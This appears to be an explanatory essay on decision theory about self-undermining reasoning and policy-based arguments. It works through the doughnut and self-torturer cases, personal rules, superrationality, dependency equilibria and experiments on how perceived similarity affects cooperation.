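# Relevantly similar decision situations and policy-based arguments against self-undermining reasoning

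## What is self-undermining reasoning, and what is the policy-based argument against it?

Some choices seem harmless individually but do harm when repeated. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, the philosopher Stephen White (2015) describes a doughnut shop that he passes on his way to the train. He is sometimes tempted by the thought that one doughnut would give him real pleasure and make practically no difference to his weight, his health or his bank account. When he resists, it is usually because he notices that he could reason this way at every visit, and that the harm from eating a doughnut every time would outweigh the pleasure. White is puzzled about how the second thought bears on the first, because the two are consistent and today's doughnut would still bring him pleasure with no significant downside.

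In White's story, the tempting thought contains no prediction, and he says it is true however many doughnuts he has eaten or will eat. Suppose he instead thinks, "I can have one now, because I shall walk past tomorrow." He is now justifying today's doughnut by predicting that he will resist tomorrow, when he will stand at the same window with the same thought available to him. If he acts on it then as well, today's prediction was wrong. This altered reasoning is self-undermining and White's original is not, though both can lead to the same weight gain.

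White's article does contain a case of the self-undermining sort. Its main subject is a puzzle by Warren Quinn about a man, the "self-torturer", who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. The dial runs from 0 to 1000. Each week he may move it up one setting, never down, and each move earns him $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but at 1000 he would gladly hand back all ten million dollars to have the thing switched off. White imagines a self-torturer who makes no plan and "just figures he'll stop" before the pain gets too bad. He never does. Every week the expectation of stopping later makes one more step look safe, and every week he takes the step. (White's own purpose in telling this is different. He wants to show that the man's error cannot lie in abandoning a plan, since he had none.)

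People do the same thing when saving money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a woman who wants a decent retirement but, as each chance to save comes near, prefers "just one more trivial indulgence before finally tightening her belt". The entry attributes this to people overvaluing rewards they can have soon, so a false forecast may not be the only cause. But "before finally" implies a forecast that she will start saving afterwards, and without that forecast the indulgence would be harder to call trivial.

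### The terms

A decision situation consists of the acts available to an agent, their possible outcomes, and the agent's beliefs and preferences at the time. The same person can therefore face different decision situations in the same shop on two days if their beliefs or preferences have changed. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation of a given kind, such as "never buy a doughnut" or "buy a doughnut on Fridays".

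Reasoning is self-undermining when it relies on a belief about the agent's choices, or about someone's predictions of them, that becomes false or improbable if the agent follows the reasoning. A policy-based argument is an argument for or against a choice based on the results of choosing that way in all relevantly similar situations. Two situations are relevantly similar when, as the agent sees it, they are alike in every respect that bears on the choice.

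How much today's choice bears on tomorrow's depends partly on one's theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results, while evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about how things will turn out. They agree about most choices. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) locates their disagreement in Newcomb problems, where evidential theory prescribes a dominated act, meaning one that does worse than some alternative however the world is. In the original problem, a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she foresaw that you would also take an open box holding $1,000. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever she has done, so the causal theorist takes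 both. The evidential theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

The same split appears in the doughnut case. If buying a doughnut today strengthens a habit, the later doughnuts count against buying today under both theories. If buying today is only a sign of what White will do tomorrow, the later doughnuts count against it only under evidential theory. A causal theorist can therefore agree that buying every day is a bad policy, and that buying today is a bad sign, but deny that either fact is a reason not to buy today.

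### The argument, step by step

Abram Demski, in *That's a Thing!*, reprints his sketch of three people who are trying to save money and each see a doodad they would like. The fool reasons that it is only one purchase and that he can save a little more in other ways. The wise person expects to allow herself similar exceptions later, until she has spent all her money, so she prefers a general policy of saving, which rules out the doodad. The very wise person sets a bar high enough to allow only a few dollars of unplanned spending in an average week, and checks whether this doodad clears it, which it usually doesn't.

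The fool's reasoning is self-undermining if the "other ways" of saving are further occasions on which he would have to resist something like a doodad. The wise person's objection to him, made fully explicit, runs as follows:

1. The reasoning recommends an act in the present situation on the ground that the agent will choose otherwise in certain other situations.
2. Those other situations are relevantly similar to the present one.
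3. So the reasoning recommends the same act in those situations.
4. So the belief that the agent will choose otherwise there is false.

The step from likeness (2) to a repeated recommendation (3) relies on reasoning being general. If nothing that bears on the choice has changed, then whatever supported buying the doodad on Monday supports buying the next one on Thursday. Likeness is a demanding condition, because the agent's beliefs are part of her situation. For Thursday to resemble Monday, she must still believe on Thursday that she will hold back on the other occasions. Someone who has watched herself give in six times may no longer believe this. If so, her seventh situation differs from the first, and she can't use the fool's reasoning because she no longer accepts its premise.

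There is a gap between (3) and (4) as well. The reasoning can recommend buying on Thursday without her actually buying. White imagines a second self-torturer who also makes no plan and assumes that he will stop in time, but who turns out to be right. White thinks this man may deserve some criticism but has avoided the central irrationality. His belief was true, so step (4) is false of him, even if the reasoning still recommended one more step on the day he stopped. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that the agent follows the reasoning wherever it applies. It then establishes exactly what the definition of self-undermining reasoning requires, which is that nobody can both follow the reasoning throughout and be right in the belief it rests on.

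If we assume only that the fool might fall for the same reasoning again, rather than that he always will, the conclusion is weaker but often still damaging enough. Suppose his budget can survive one doodad only if he resists on each of the next ten occasions, and each time he has an independent one-in-five chance of giving in to the same reasoning. The probability that he resists all ten times is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so his confidence that his budget will survive is misplaced.

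The pattern also occurs between two people. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), which deals with choices made by agents who may have copies or counterparts, defines a "linking" as a claim about how two agents' decisions go together. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two players who think alike each believe that they will decide oppositely, each compares defecting against a cooperator with cooperating against a defector. Each prefers the first, so both defect, and the belief is false because both acted on it. If they instead believe that they will decide alike, both cooperate and the belief comes true. The paper calls this second kind of linking self-confirming. It adds that causal decision theory can be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking of its own, roughly that the other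 agent will maximise utility as if the two decisions were independent. So whether a defector's reasoning is self-undermining depends on what she expected of the other player.

### A false belief and a bad policy are different faults

The four steps are an argument that the reasoner is incoherent. White's second thought at the shop, that daily doughnuts would not be worth it, supports a different objection, that the reasoner is following a policy with bad results. People often raise the two objections together and can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

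An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. A woman will pass the shop 100 times. Each doughnut gives her 1 unit of pleasure, but if she eats more than ten in total, she loses 200. Suppose first that she expects to eat none on the other 99 visits. Eating now gives her 1 and abstaining gives her 0, so she eats. If she reasons this way every time, she eats 100 doughnuts and ends up with 100 − 200 = −100, and her expectation about the other visits is wrong each time.

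Suppose instead that she expects to eat on all the other 99 visits. The loss will then come whether or not she eats now. Eating leaves her at −100 and abstaining leaves her at 99 − 200 = −101, so she still eats. If she reasons this way at every visit, she again eats 100 doughnuts and ends at −100, but now her forecast is right every time, so she is not being incoherent. Her policy still does far worse than never eating, which would get her 0, or eating at every tenth visit, which would get her 10 and is roughly the very wise saver's approach.

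The numbers are crude because they assign all the harm to the eleventh doughnut, while the harm in White's case builds up too gradually to notice. But they illustrate a difficulty for the policy-based argument, which is that convincing the woman her first forecast is false is not enough to make her stop. If she replaces it with the second forecast, she becomes coherent and keeps eating.

Reasoning can also rely on a false forecast without leading to a bad result. Suppose a man who dislikes exercise takes the stairs to his office every morning, each time telling himself that he can bear it because he will take the lift tomorrow. His forecast is always false, but climbing the stairs every day improves the health of his heart.

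Anyone who makes the charge of bad results must also show that a verdict on the policy carries over to the individual act, and that step is disputed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers plans, each of which specifies an act for every choice point in a sequence. He discusses a scenario in which some forms of causal decision theory make a plan rational to choose but not rational to carry out. An agent with such a theory could rank "abstain every time" above "eat every time", if those were her options, and still rank eating above abstaining at each visit. The charge of incoherence avoids this difficulty, because a false belief is a defect in the reasoning for today's act whatever one thinks about policies. But it removes only one reason for eating the doughnut, and there may be others.

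### Theories that undermine themselves

Decision theorists also call whole theories of choice "self-undermining", in a different sense from the one above. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) considers what a decision theory implies when it is applied to the choice of which decision theory to use. A theory is self-recommending if it permits its own use and self-undermining if it does not. Pettigrew claims that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If one were, all its verdicts about what is permissible would be right, including the verdict that using it is impermissible. But it could hardly be irrational, at least for an ideal agent, to use a theory whose verdicts are all right. Showing that a theory is self-recommending proves much less than showing that it is self-undermining, because even a theory that permits everything is self-recommending.

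To run the test, Pettigrew treats the rival theories as options in one large decision problem. The agent does not know which everyday problem she will face, and the utility of each theory is the utility of the option it would lead her to choose in that problem. Expected utility theory weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It passes the test easily because, in every everyday problem *D*, it leads her to choose an option with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of that option is at least that of the option any rival *T* would lead her to choose in *D*, and averaging over all the problems she might face preserves this inequality.

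Theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes do worse. Pettigrew calculates that many versions of Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory rank some less extreme version above themselves. His draft also found that nearly all the rules for agents with imprecise probabilities undermine themselves. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) keeps the result about risk for some ways of being uncertain about which decisions lie ahead, but finds instead that popular rules for imprecise probabilities "never straightforwardly undermine themselves".

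Pettigrew arrives at this test by criticizing exploitability arguments, which show that a theory leads an agent through a sequence of choices to a worse result than she could have guaranteed. His example is maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. An agent faces two choices, each between a sure thing and a gamble on tomorrow's weather.

| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it does not |
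|---|---|---|
| First choice: sure thing | 1 | 1 |
| First choice: gamble | 3 | 0 |
| Second choice: sure thing | 1 | 1 |
| Second choice: gamble | 0 | 3 |
| Both sure things | 2 | 2 |
| Both gambles | 3 | 3 |

Each gamble yields 0 at worst and each sure thing yields 1, so an agent who follows maximin takes the sure thing both times and ends with 2. Taking both gambles would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

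Pettigrew objects that this shows only how maximin performs in one pair of problems, or in others built like it, and that a theory that does badly there may make up for it elsewhere. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives this objection some support by showing how to construct a problem that makes trouble for any given theory. Agents who follow the targeted theory get $1,000 if it recommends a transparent box and nothing if it recommends an opaque one, while an agent who follows a different theory may do nothing wrong by taking the opaque box. If such a problem exists for every theory, a theory's doing badly in one problem is not much of a reason to reject it. Maximin also passes Pettigrew's own test, despite doing badly in the weather example. The worst that can happen to someone who uses it is that she faces a problem in which both options give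 the minimum payoff, and that could happen to someone who uses any other theory.

The same complaint can be raised against policy-based arguments, which also look at a restricted class of situations, those relevantly similar to the present one. It has no force against the charge that the agent's reasoning is incoherent, because if her forecast about her later visits to the shop is false, doing well in other parts of her life will not make it true. But it has considerable force against the charge that her reasoning leads to bad results. A habit of judging each purchase on its own merits might serve a person badly at the doughnut shop and well in many other places, so the verdict depends largely on which situations are included in the class.

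The two senses of "self-undermining" are independent. An agent can maximise expected utility, and so use a theory that recommends itself, while relying on a forecast of her own restraint that her choices will falsify. Pettigrew's proof covers only Leonard Savage's version of the theory, in which the state of the world does not depend on what the agent chooses, and he leaves the causal and evidential versions for later work. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a rival to both of those versions, objects that causal theory advises agents to change their way of making decisions as soon as possible, and assumes that the correct theory would "endorse its own use".

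### The reply from a uniquely worst outcome

The claim that two situations are alike is the easiest of the four steps for an agent to contest. Lauren Lee, whose comments Demski reprints, treats shopping while hungry and shopping while full as different classes of situation because she has noticed that she behaves differently in them. A hungry shopper who buys a snack can consistently expect not to buy one when full. But differences are easy to find. *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions* discusses Chris Leong's example of a person with a rule against cookies who comes across what people generally consider the best cookies in the state. The person thinks it clearly optimal to make an exception this once and keep the rule afterwards, but next week another treat, such as a cake, will also have something special about it.

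A more serious difference arises when only one of the situations involves an outcome that the agent ranks below every other. Suppose the saver spends part of her savings on an operation without which she will die. She can afford it only if she leaves the rest alone afterwards, and she expects to do so. The objector replies that she will reason the same way when she sees the next doodad. But passing up a doodad carries no risk comparable to death, and the threat of death is so salient that her deliberation about the operation depends on it. Reasoning that supports spending because of that threat does not support spending without it. If so, the situations are not relevantly similar, premise (2) is false, and her belief that she will hold back later may well be true.

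The objector can reply that every decision situation has some outcome the agent ranks lowest, even if it is only going home without the doodad, and that she may treat that outcome as the one to avoid no matter what. The saver then has to explain how death differs from the lowest-ranked outcome in any other situation.

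## What ties one choice to another?

Whether the saver's operation is relevantly like a doodad matters only if her choice about one bears on her choice about the other. Similarity alone does not guarantee this. Suppose two strangers in different cities are each deciding whether to eat the same kind of doughnut, with the same beliefs and the same appetite. Most people would say that neither has any reason to take the other's decision into account. So a policy-based argument needs the choices to be similar, and it also needs something that makes choosing one way in one case go together with choosing the same way in the other.

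A woman passes the doughnut shop on Tuesday and again on Wednesday. Her two choices may be tied in four ways. The tie is causal if buying on Tuesday makes her more likely to buy on Wednesday, perhaps by strengthening a habit or setting a precedent. It is evidential if buying on Tuesday indicates what she will do on Wednesday without affecting it. It is rational if she has the same reasons on both days, so that good reasons for buying on Tuesday are also good reasons on Wednesday. It is computational if a fixed procedure in her brain turns the sight of a doughnut into a decision on both days, giving the same result for the same input. Several of these ties usually hold at once, so it is easy to establish one and then draw a conclusion that only another would support.

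### Habits, precedents and personal rules

Causal ties are the least controversial, because causal and evidential theorists both count the effects of a choice. The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases an account of willpower on them in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He cites evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A person may therefore choose a small, immediate reward over a larger, later one that she preferred when both were further away. Ainslie argues that a personal rule, such as "no doughnuts on weekdays", helps because the person sees today's choice as a precedent for a series of choices, and so compares one series of rewards with another.

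Suppose, for example, that a reward *d* days away is worth its size divided by 1 + *d*. Eating a doughnut is worth 3 now, and abstaining brings a benefit of size 10 in three days, which is worth 10/4 = 2.5 now, so eating is worth more if the choice is considered alone. But suppose that the same choice will come up again in one week and in two. Eating all three times is worth 3 + 3/8 + 3/15, or about 3.58, which is less than the value of abstaining all three times, 10/4 + 10/11 + 10/18, or about 3.96.

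A third plan is to eat today and abstain on the other two occasions. It is worth 3 + 10/11 + 10/18, or about 4.46, more than either of the uniform series. The fool reasons this way about the doodad, and the reasoning would be correct if today's choice had no bearing on the later ones. Ainslie answers that a lapse damages the person's confidence that she will keep to her rule. Once she no longer expects to keep it, she expects to gain less from abstaining on any one occasion, and she is more likely to give in.

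Eating today gains 0.5, and abstaining rather than eating on both later occasions is worth about 0.89 from today's standpoint. So if a lapse changes only the probability that she abstains on those occasions, it must lower that probability by more than 56 percentage points to do more harm than good. With ten later occasions instead of two, a drop of about 24 points would be enough. For many people, eating one doughnut does not lower the probability that much, and then the causal tie is real but too weak to support the rule.

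This tie also depends on memory. If the woman forgot Tuesday's doughnut overnight, and it left no trace in her habits, it could not discourage her on Wednesday. But she would still be the same person at the same window, so her choice on Tuesday might still be a good indication of what she will do next.

### Like reasons, like verdicts

If two essays are word for word the same and the first deserves a B, so does the second, even if the teacher gives it a C. Choices are rationally tied in the same way. If the woman's reasons on Tuesday justify buying a doughnut, and she has the same reasons on Wednesday, they justify buying one on Wednesday too. This tie concerns what she ought to do on Wednesday, and she may still do something else.

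In the argument against the fool, then, the rational tie supports only the inference that similar situations call for the same recommendation. It supports even less when the reasons merely permit an act. If taking the stairs is as reasonable as taking the lift, then it is so every morning, and a man may take the stairs on Tuesday and the lift on Wednesday without inconsistency.

Douglas Hofstadter introduced superrationality in a 1983 column in *Scientific American* as an attempt to get from what people ought to choose to what they will choose. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* retells it as a game for twenty players who cannot communicate and who care only about their own money. A player who answers C ("cooperate") gives each of the other nineteen $2. A player who answers D ("defect") gives herself $5. Whatever the others do, D leaves her $5 richer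 than C. Yet each player gets $38 (19 × $2) if everyone answers C, and only $5 if everyone answers D.

Hofstadter adds that all the players are rational and know it. He argues that the problem has one rational answer and that each player will find it, so they will all give the same answer. Since $38 each is better than $5 each, the rational answer is C.

Hofstadter grants the obvious objection that a player who writes C does not make anyone else write C. In the passage Oesterheld quotes, he replies that the players are working out an answer rather than choosing it: "Schoolchildren do not choose what 507 divided by 13 is; they figure it out." If reasoning leads one player to C, it will lead the others there too, even though the players do not influence each other.

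But the comparison with arithmetic cuts both ways. A child who writes 40 has not discovered that the rest of the class will write 40. She has made a mistake, and the others, if they are competent, will write 39. In the same way, if D is the rational answer, a player who writes C has learned nothing encouraging about the others. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, makes a related complaint about what other philosophers call the mirror principle, which says that two people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Spohn accepts that both should cooperate, but he finds the argument "too quick", because mutual defection satisfies the principle as well. Something else has to show that cooperating is rational before the players can rely on one another to do it. (When Hofstadter tried a similar game on twenty of his friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated, so they had certainly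 not all figured out the same thing.)

### What one choice indicates about others

Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity. If the twenty players think in similar ways about strange problems like this one, each player's answer is evidence about the others' answers. A player can use this evidence without knowing which answer is rational, and it need not be conclusive. Cooperating costs her $5 and each further cooperator brings her $2, so an evidential theorist will cooperate if doing so raises the number of others she expects to cooperate by more than 2.5. If that increase is spread evenly over the nineteen other players, each one's probability of cooperating must rise by about 13 percentage points.

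The causal theorist objects again that her answer affects nobody else's. Oesterheld grants that the case for defecting is sound if only effects count. He disputes that condition by appealing to a version of the game in which the other nineteen players are exact copies of you in identical surroundings. Defecting still pays $5 more whatever they do, but he finds that argument much less persuasive once you know that they will do whatever you do. He doesn't expect to meet many cases like this. Even if he received such a letter, he would not be nearly certain that the others would answer as he did.

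The strength of an evidential tie depends on what else the agent knows. In Oesterheld's variant of the game, a postal worker with an almost perfect record of prediction tells the player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. She now expects $2 if she cooperates and $7 if she defects, and she learns almost nothing more about the others from her own choice. Oesterheld thinks she would have done better to commit herself to cooperating before she heard the prediction, since players like her would probably have done the same. Something similar can happen to one person over time. A woman who has a diary of her last five hundred visits to the doughnut shop learns little about herself from the next one. If the diary shows that she nearly always buys, it refutes the fool's forecast that she will abstain in future. But it also makes abstaining today only slight evidence that she will abstain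 later, which can weaken her evidential reason for resisting.

The tie also depends on why the agent chooses as she does. Oesterheld points out that if you cooperate only because you accept superrationality, your choice is no evidence of what people who reject it will do. You also can't easily tailor the reasoning to your own advantage. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who adopts the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" because he wants everybody but himself to cooperate. Other players have no reason to exempt Dennis, but one who thinks as he does, say Dana, will adopt a policy that exempts Dana. Dennis's choice is therefore evidence that others will make exceptions for themselves.

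Even a weak tie can matter if it links one choice to enough others. Oesterheld is mainly interested in a universe so large that it contains vast numbers of people who reason alike and can never interact. If your cooperating raises each of a billion such people's probability of cooperating by 1 percentage point, the expected number of cooperators rises by ten million. This holds whether or not their choices are independent of one another. An evidential theorist who faces thousands of future choices about doughnuts can do the same calculation on a smaller scale.

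Some people hope that making a choice now is evidence that they won't make it again later. A man might think that giving in and buying something today will shame him into restraint tomorrow. This could be true of two days, but not to any great extent of a long series, because if Tuesday's choice is always the opposite of Monday's, and Wednesday's the opposite of Tuesday's, then Wednesday's is the same as Monday's.

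Oesterheld gives a general lower limit on the average covariance between choices. If each of *n* choices is counted as 1 or 0, the variance of a single choice is at most 1/4. The variance of their total is the sum of the individual variances and all the covariances between different choices, and it cannot be negative. The average covariance between two different choices is therefore at least −1/(4(*n* − 1)). For 100 visits to the shop, this limit is about −0.0025, whereas the average can be as high as 0.25 if the choices always match.

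Evidential ties also exist where few people would want to act on them. In an example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's that Oesterheld discusses, most people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, because a gene called CGTA causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. The gum itself is protective. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers; among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Everyone therefore has a reason to chew, but chewing seems to be evidence of having the gene. If evidential reasoning leads people not to chew, that is a problem for such reasoning, and also for anyone who uses it to turn down a doughnut.

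Oesterheld has two replies. The first is that the gene presumably works by making people want gum, so a person who decides by reasoning from the medical study, and not from the desire, may learn nothing about her genes from her choice. The second is that the link between players who reason alike is logical, unlike the link between gum and abscesses. If two agents implement the same way of deciding and it yields "cooperate" in one, then it also yields "cooperate" in the other. On this view, a theory of choice may take the logical link into account while ignoring correlations that run through a gene.

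### The same procedure run twice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a case where this logical link is as strong as it can be. You are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it too far away for any signal between you to arrive in time to matter, and gives both of you the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. Carlsmith also asks you to imagine that each of you has a whiteboard. Whatever you write on yours, your copy writes on its own, so you could not make the boards differ even for a reward of ten million dollars.

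Under causal decision theory, you should take the thousand. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that your copy will do the same, which leaves a 1 per cent chance that it will send you the million. These probabilities are held fixed whichever option you consider, so sending the million is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 to you, and taking the thousand is worth $11,000. Carlsmith objects that you should expect neither amount, because you and your copy cannot choose differently. If you send the million, you will certainly receive a million, and if you take the thousand, you will end up with a thousand.

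A causal theorist can accept all of this and still defect. Your copy's act is already fixed by his program and inputs, nothing you do can alter it, and you are $1,000 better off taking the money whatever he does. But your own act is fixed by the same program and inputs. Carlsmith replies that if you can still choose, as most philosophers think people can in a deterministic world, it is arbitrary to treat your own act as open and the copy's as settled. He says you have a kind of non-causal control over your copy. Both sides agree that your choice does not cause your copy's, so the dispute is about whether this non-causal control should count when you weigh your options.

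The timing of the choice can turn a computational tie into a causal one. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a causal theorist who doesn't care about her copies learns that she will be copied overnight and will play the donation game against the copies tomorrow. She has a manual on binding herself by self-hypnosis. She should use it today to make herself cooperate, because today she can still affect what all of them will do. Tomorrow, if she hasn't bound herself, she should defect according to the same theory, although the copies will be exactly as similar to her as before.

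People are not copied, and their inputs differ at least slightly from day to day. On Wednesday the woman at the doughnut shop remembers Tuesday. Carlsmith thinks that small differences, such as you wearing a blue hat and your copy a red one, would leave most of the correlation between your choices intact. He is less sure about a light that tells you your copy has already chosen, since some people start to reason differently when they see it. Memory can change a person's reasoning in the same way. It links Wednesday's choice to Tuesday's causally, through precedent and habit, but it also changes Wednesday's input, which weakens the computational link.

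### Dependency equilibria

Spohn tries to make room for tied choices within game theory itself. The standard solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing her own strategy while the other player's stays the same. Spohn's alternative, the dependency equilibrium, lets the other player's act vary with hers. It is a probability distribution over pairs of acts such that every act a player might perform has the highest expected utility given that she performs it. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be Ann's utility if she does *a* and Bob does *b*. Then for every act *a* with positive probability, and every alternative *a*′,

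Σ P(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ P(*b* | *a*′) *u*(*a*′, *b*),

where both sums run over Bob's possible acts, and the same must hold for Bob with the roles reversed. In the condition for a Nash equilibrium, Bob's act has the same probability on both sides.

In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and one who cooperates alone gets 0. One of its dependency equilibria is this:

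| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Ann defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob does so with probability 3/4, and her expected utility is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, Bob cooperates with probability 1/4, and her expected utility is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. The acts are equally good for her, so she can do either. Certain cooperation by both players is also a dependency equilibrium, and no other is better for either of them. The probability of Bob's act given that Ann defects is undefined if she is certain not to defect, so Spohn approaches certainty through distributions that give every pair of acts a positive probability. If Bob nearly always defects in the rare cases when Ann does, defecting brings her about 1 and cooperating about 2.

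Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one. So Spohn has shown that cooperation can be rational when the players believe their choices are correlated in the right way, but not that they must believe this. He says they are free to break the connection, in which case they defect.

Spohn himself raises the causal objection that his equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense". The players act independently, yet Bob's act appears to depend on Ann's and Ann's on Bob's, which would be a causal loop. He answers that two events can be correlated because something else causes both. In his view, an agent's act is caused by her decision situation, meaning her own view of her options and the beliefs and desires that go into it. Ann's and Bob's decision situations may have a common cause, so neither of them has to think that one act causes the other.

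A later paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, raises the rejoinder that players' choices in models of games are exogenous, meaning that they are interventions from outside and nothing else in the model causes them. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm because the weather moves it, but someone who pushes the needle down with her finger learns nothing about the weather. If Ann's choice is like pushing the needle, a common cause can't make it evidence about Bob's. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, has the agent include her own present and future decision situations in her causal model, which makes her choice more like a barometer reading caused by the weather.

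The same question arises for one person over time. If the woman at the shop thinks Tuesday's choice comes from the same standing temptation she will face on Wednesday, she can treat it as a sign of what she will choose then. If she instead sees it as a fresh intervention, she can't treat it as a sign, and she may see no harm in one more doughnut.

### Dependence functions

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, offer a general way to represent an agent's beliefs about the ties between choices. The agent has a policy π₀, which in their setting gives a probability for each available act. Her situation contains "dependants", which may be other people, copies of her or predictions about her. A dependence function *F* maps her policy to a policy for each dependant, so that dependant *j* has the policy π*ⱼ* = *Fⱼ*(π₀).

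If there are only two acts and *p* is the probability that the agent cooperates, then *F*(*p*) is the probability that the dependant does. The dependant is in effect a copy of the agent when *F*(*p*) = *p*, and their choices are not tied if *F*(*p*) is the same for every *p*. A policy is optimal *ex ante*, or from a standpoint before the situation arises, if it has the highest expected utility once the dependants' policies have been adjusted to match it. The function does not specify why the dependants' policies are related to the agent's, so a causal theorist can accept the whole description and still deny that it gives her a reason to act.

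Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug in between that wipes out her memory of the first decision, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if they both cooperate, 2 if they both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She believes that Theodora thinks much as she does but is less decisive, so that the probability of Theodora's cooperating on each occasion is

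*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

*F*(*p*) is 5/6 if Dorothea is certain to cooperate and 1/6 if she is certain to defect. The expected utility of her policy is 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)², so either certain policy is worth 25/12, or about 2.08. But cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is worth about 2.19, which Cooper and colleagues identify as the optimum. Because *F* is almost flat near *p* = 1, Dorothea gains more from defecting about 12 per cent of the time than she loses through the effect on what she can expect of Theodora. A person who considers only always cooperating or never cooperating would miss this policy, just as the wise saver misses her best policy when she rules out every doodad.

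Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal theorist could be brought to follow such a policy. Suppose Dorothea thinks that Theodora makes each decision by running three simulations of her, then doing what most of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. This gives exactly the function above. But then Dorothea cannot be sure that she isn't one of the simulations. There are six of them and one real Dorothea, so by the paper's counting rule she should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. A simulated Dorothea's choice causally affects Theodora.

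Given these beliefs, cooperating with probability 0.88 is now acceptable to causal theory, in the sense that an agent who expects to follow that policy has no causal reason to depart from it. Always defecting is acceptable in the same sense, and so is cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy of all. The causal theorist may therefore follow the best policy, but her theory doesn't help her pick it out from the others.

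### How strong the tie has to be

The psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory of subjective expected relative similarity specifies how similar two players must be for cooperation to be the better choice. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) presents a derivation that uses the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. *T* is the temptation payoff, for defecting when the other player cooperates. *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* is the punishment for mutual defection, and *S* is the sucker's payoff, for cooperating when the other player defects. The payoffs always rank *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

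Let *p* now be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever it is. Cooperating is worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*, and defecting is worth *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*. Cooperating is therefore better when

*p*(*R* − *P*) > (1 − *p*)(*T* − *S*),

that is, when

*p* > (*T* − *S*)/(*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. With the payoffs in Spohn's game, it is 3/4. Ann was indifferent between her two acts because the probability of a match in the equilibrium in the table above is also 3/4.

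Making the sucker's payoff worse raises the threshold. If *S* falls from 0 to −10 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 15/17, or about 0.88. With *S* = −1,000 it is 1,005/1,007, or about 0.998. The threshold always stays below 1 because a player gets *S* only if the two choices differ, so she can ignore *S* if the tie is perfect. If the tie has any chance of failing, a low enough *S* gives cooperation a lower expected payoff than defection.

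The derivation uses a single *p* for both options, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose that 80 per cent of people cooperate whatever you do. The probability of a match is then 0.8 if you cooperate, which is above 0.71, but only 0.2 if you defect. With *S* = 0 again, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2, so expecting a match when you cooperate is not enough to justify cooperating. The probability of a match can be above one half for both options only if the other player's choice varies with yours. The causal theorist will reject the calculation even then, because she keeps the probability that the other player cooperates fixed while she compares her options, and defecting then always comes out ahead.

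In repeated games a player can estimate *p* from past rounds. If the two players' choices matched in two rounds out of three, *p* is about 0.67, which is below 0.71, so she should defect. She can also create similarity by imitating the other player, which adds a causal tie to the evidential one. In *Fusing enacted and expected mimicry generates a winning strategy*, Fischer, Frid and colleagues tested a model that combines imitation with the expectation of being imitated, using computer simulations rather than people.

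Fischer and Savranevski tested the one-shot theory on 504 students. Pairs of participants first sat side by side and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols recorded a basketball player's shots or coin tosses. They could see each other's guesses on the last six. They then went to separate cubicles and played a single game for money, without communicating. Before learning the result, each rated how closely the other's thought processes resembled their own.

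Two of the eight games were prisoner's dilemmas. Both had *T* = 20, *R* = 16 and *S* = 1, but *P* was 4 in the first and 12 in the second, which gives thresholds of 0.61 and 0.83. In the first, 73.6 per cent of players cooperated, and in the second, 43.5 per cent did. The other six games were three versions each of chicken and the battle of the sexes, with thresholds of about 0.35, 0.61 and 0.83. As the threshold rose, cooperation fell from 95.2 to 62.7 to 54.7 per cent in chicken, and from 80 to 47.4 to 41.9 per cent in the battle of the sexes.

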